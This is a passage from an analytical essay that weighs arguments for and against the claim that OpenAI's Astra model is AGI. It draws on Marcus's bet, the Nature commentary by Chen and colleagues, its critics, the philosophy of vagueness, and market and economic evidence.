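Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten, according to the news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The public evidence is best for two of them. Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people do, though those games are much smaller than commercial video games. It also formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers in a set from different areas of mathematics.

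A panel of judges will decide the official count, which could be higher than Marcus's. The judges can credit a task that no system has attempted if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. There is no reason to expect a verdict before the deadline.

The threshold is very high, because even a system that completed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four meant to test the limits of human talent. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult could pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus helped to write that definition and then shifted the debate to a list closer to superintelligence.

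The charge is only partly fair. Marcus published the list 20 months before Astra, and 10 months before the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, so he did not invent a new test when a machine came close. But the bet treats eight successes as sufficient evidence of AGI, and a machine could fall short of eight and still match a well-educated adult. Marcus's count therefore shows that Astra has not passed a demanding test, but it doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI.

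### The case that AGI is already here

Seven months before Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego made the strongest argument that AGI exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, that the leading language models of the time had general intelligence by reasonable standards.

They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and assume that individual people have general intelligence. No person knows everything or masters every field, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they also think it doesn't require human-like thinking or superhuman abilities.

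People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to machines, using three tiers of evidence:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
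3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They found that the leading models met the first two tiers, and they considered the third unnecessary because almost no human meets it. The argument is stronger now than in February because AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an achievement that arguably belongs in the third tier.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections. They argue that a language model does not need a body to be intelligent, because people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio. It does not need to set its own goals either, because the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. Models need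 far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The answer about chess works only if intelligence means what a system can do now. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so by its definition the master who learned more slowly is the less intelligent of the two. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out another weakness, which is that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". They could reply that their definition covers only "almost all" tasks, and only cognitive ones, but a critic could then ask why controlling a hand isn't cognitive.

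They criticise the habit of always predicting failure just beyond what machines have achieved. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a web page of excerpts, quotes them as calling it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The description fits critics who list new predicted failures after each success, but not those who fixed their standard in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did.

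Forrester, a consultancy, also set its criteria in advance. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and it expected a first, "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. Forrester declared that stage reached when Astra wrote its own software libraries during ARC-AGI-3's games. The threshold was low, however, because the first stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with either the word "general" or Forrester's own definition.

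### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the Nature commentary in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to mean good benchmark results. But a survey published about two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, as Aguilera Briones notes, so nobody can claim to defend the one original meaning.

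Their main argument is that similar behavior can come from different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds succeeded even with new ones, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

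This experiment shows a difference in performance as well as process, because a good judge of news should know when the evidence is weak. A critic who relies on such failures has to check whether newer models still make them. Some of the other evidence is now outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks, and that the models' solutions to some open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. Since then, Astra has reached a time horizon of about a work week, and AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

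The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, objected to judging intelligence by behavior at all. A large enough lookup table could answer any typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table might not fit in the universe, but cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The objection also doesn't affect definitions like OpenAI's, which concern only what a system can do.

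Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, reports two Australian experts' different reasons for doubt. One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since Astra still failed some of the easy questions on Humanity's First Exam, although on a single try it answered more of them correctly than people did on average. Walsh requires a machine to match all human cognitive abilities, which is a stricter standard than matching a person.

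Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans," at what tasks, and with which tools. She denies that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The same reasoning would also prevent anyone from saying that Astra is *not* AGI. It justifies withholding a verdict, and it counts against both Huang's confidence and Marcus's.

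### Ability and exposure

Subasioglu and Subasioglu, in a revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), make a more technical objection to the tiers of evidence. A person who has never studied Portuguese is not unintelligent for failing a Portuguese exam, because intelligence tests try to separate the capacity to learn from what someone has happened to learn. They write that a benchmark score instead measures "the joint product of capacity and exposure".

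A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose a system has seen a share e of a test's questions in training and always gets those right, and that it solves each of the others with probability c. Its expected score is

S = e + (1 − e)c

A score of 80 percent could then come from a system that has seen none of the questions and solves 80 percent of them, one that has seen half and solves 60 percent of the rest, or one that has seen three quarters and solves 20 percent of the rest. Outsiders can't tell which from the score alone, and they don't know e because companies keep their training data private.

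New questions remove this problem by bringing e close to zero. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite ARC-AGI-2, a test built to resist memorization, where systems scored in the low single digits. The best models now exceed 95 percent on it, and Astra did almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's withheld games. Exposure to similar puzzles may still have helped, but memorization of the answers is unlikely to explain these results.

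The objection also matters more for some definitions than for others. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish "human-level" intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from "human-like" intelligence (thinking the way people do), and say their framework concerns human-like intelligence. Chen and colleagues claim only human-level intelligence. An employer who wants a contract translated has no reason to care whether the translator learns quickly or has merely read a lot, provided the next contract resembles earlier ones.

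### Clear from afar, vague at the border

When language models could barely write a paragraph, hardly anybody thought they were AGI. They are now far more capable, and experts disagree more about whether they qualify. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, explains this by comparing AGI to a region that looks distinct from far away but has a vague border. Travelers who are far away can agree that they haven't arrived, but as they get close they may disagree about where the border is.

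Philosophers have studied this kind of vagueness since antiquity through the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, someone could remove 9,999 grains from a heap of 10,000, one at a time, and the last grain would still be a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. The usual lesson is that a word can have clear cases on both sides without a sharp border between them. Ten thousand grains can make a heap and one grain cannot, while forty may be a matter of opinion.

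Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, handles doubtful cases by considering every reasonable way to draw the line. A statement is true if it holds for all of them, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither. "A pocket calculator is AGI" is false on every reasonable definition, but "Astra is AGI" is true on some and false on others, so under this theory it is neither true nor false. Chen and colleagues make the related point that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, though people still recognize the clear cases.

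Vagueness can also explain why agreement fell. Suppose judges rate AI from 0 to 100, and each has a private threshold for AGI. The thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If a share p of the judges would call a system AGI, two judges chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| AI's capability | Judges who call it AGI | Chance that two judges agree |
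|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 16% | 73% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 84% | 73% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Agreement is lowest halfway across the border region and rises again on the far side. So if Irving is right and people keep their thresholds, the quarrel should fade as systems improve. It would not fade completely if some people require something that greater capability can't supply, such as a living body. If a fifth of the judges require one, the chance that two judges agree can't rise back above 68 percent. If all the judges raise their thresholds as fast as AI improves, agreement stays low.

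AGI is also a vaguer concept than a heap, because it involves many abilities and a heap depends mostly on the number of grains. Astra is better than nearly everyone at mathematics and worse than many children at some picture puzzles. People who agree on all of its scores may still disagree about which abilities matter, and improving the abilities it already has won't settle that.

A vague threshold for AGI can still be crossed, but people can't identify the first model to cross it. Brockman's guess that the crossing lies somewhere between the previous model and the next one therefore makes more sense than Huang's claim that it happened with Astra.

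### Is AGI the kind of thing that arrives?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a second explanation in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They argue that people care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as rapid growth or catastrophe, but have to define it by properties of the AI system. Those properties are only weakly linked to the effects, which also depend on how people deploy the system and on other inventions that must come first. Definitions keep multiplying because none of them captures what people care about. On this view, people can tell whether a system was AGI only in retrospect.

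Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. After the bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its use soon helped to end a war. They argue that a company's declaration of AGI should change nothing for businesses, developers or governments.

When US markets reopened after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent, while those of CoreWeave, a computing company heavily dependent on OpenAI, rose by 15 percent. Luria attributed such gains to OpenAI having retaken the lead in AI, which investors could believe without thinking AGI had arrived. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look at interest rates after inflation rather than share prices, because these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. Those interest rates barely changed in response to Astra. Investors did not treat the announcement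 as the start of a new era, though they can be wrong.

OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI before taking precautions, because those followed from a narrower threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. As Axios reported, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and restricted the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

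The idea of recognizing AGI in retrospect also appeals to people who think it is already here. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* predicted that later generations would see the language models of that time as the first true AGI, much as people now see ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. But ENIAC is called general-purpose because it could run many kinds of program, which its builders could check at once. If AGI also depends only on what a system can do, as Chen and colleagues believe, nobody has to wait for its effects on the economy to recognize it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite small economic gains as evidence against AGI, but the same reply applies, since slow adoption could also explain those gains.

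In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Buntz describes an experiment that fits this view, in which AI agents spent six days on research projects with budgets of $3,000. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

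Such a gap would help explain the dispute over Astra. A mathematician who sees a score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath and an office worker who has to supervise every step are seeing different parts of the same technology. Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI and described spending three hours "babysitting" GPT-5.6 as it moved his old playlists to another music service. His experience is only weak evidence about Astra, since he was using a different model.

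### Who may declare AGI

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for such disputes that uses existing definitions of AGI instead of adding another. It scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim, then audits who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may change the definition.

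Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim, not those based on human intelligence tests, learning efficiency or a scheme of capabilities. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts on AGI.

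These results rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025 and on one author's scores, so others would need to repeat the assessment. The verdict on learning efficiency is the most likely to change, because Astra has matched people's efficiency in ARC-AGI-3's games, although ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. The finding about economic definitions still seems right for Astra.

The audit is more useful than the scores for judging Huang's post. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips and holds a stake in OpenAI, and he named nobody to certify or verify the claim. By September he had also stopped mentioning the definition he gave in March. He could still be right, but other people have no way to check. He could fix much of this by returning to the March definition and letting an outside auditor apply it, since a billion-dollar company built by an AI agent alone would not be hard to recognize.
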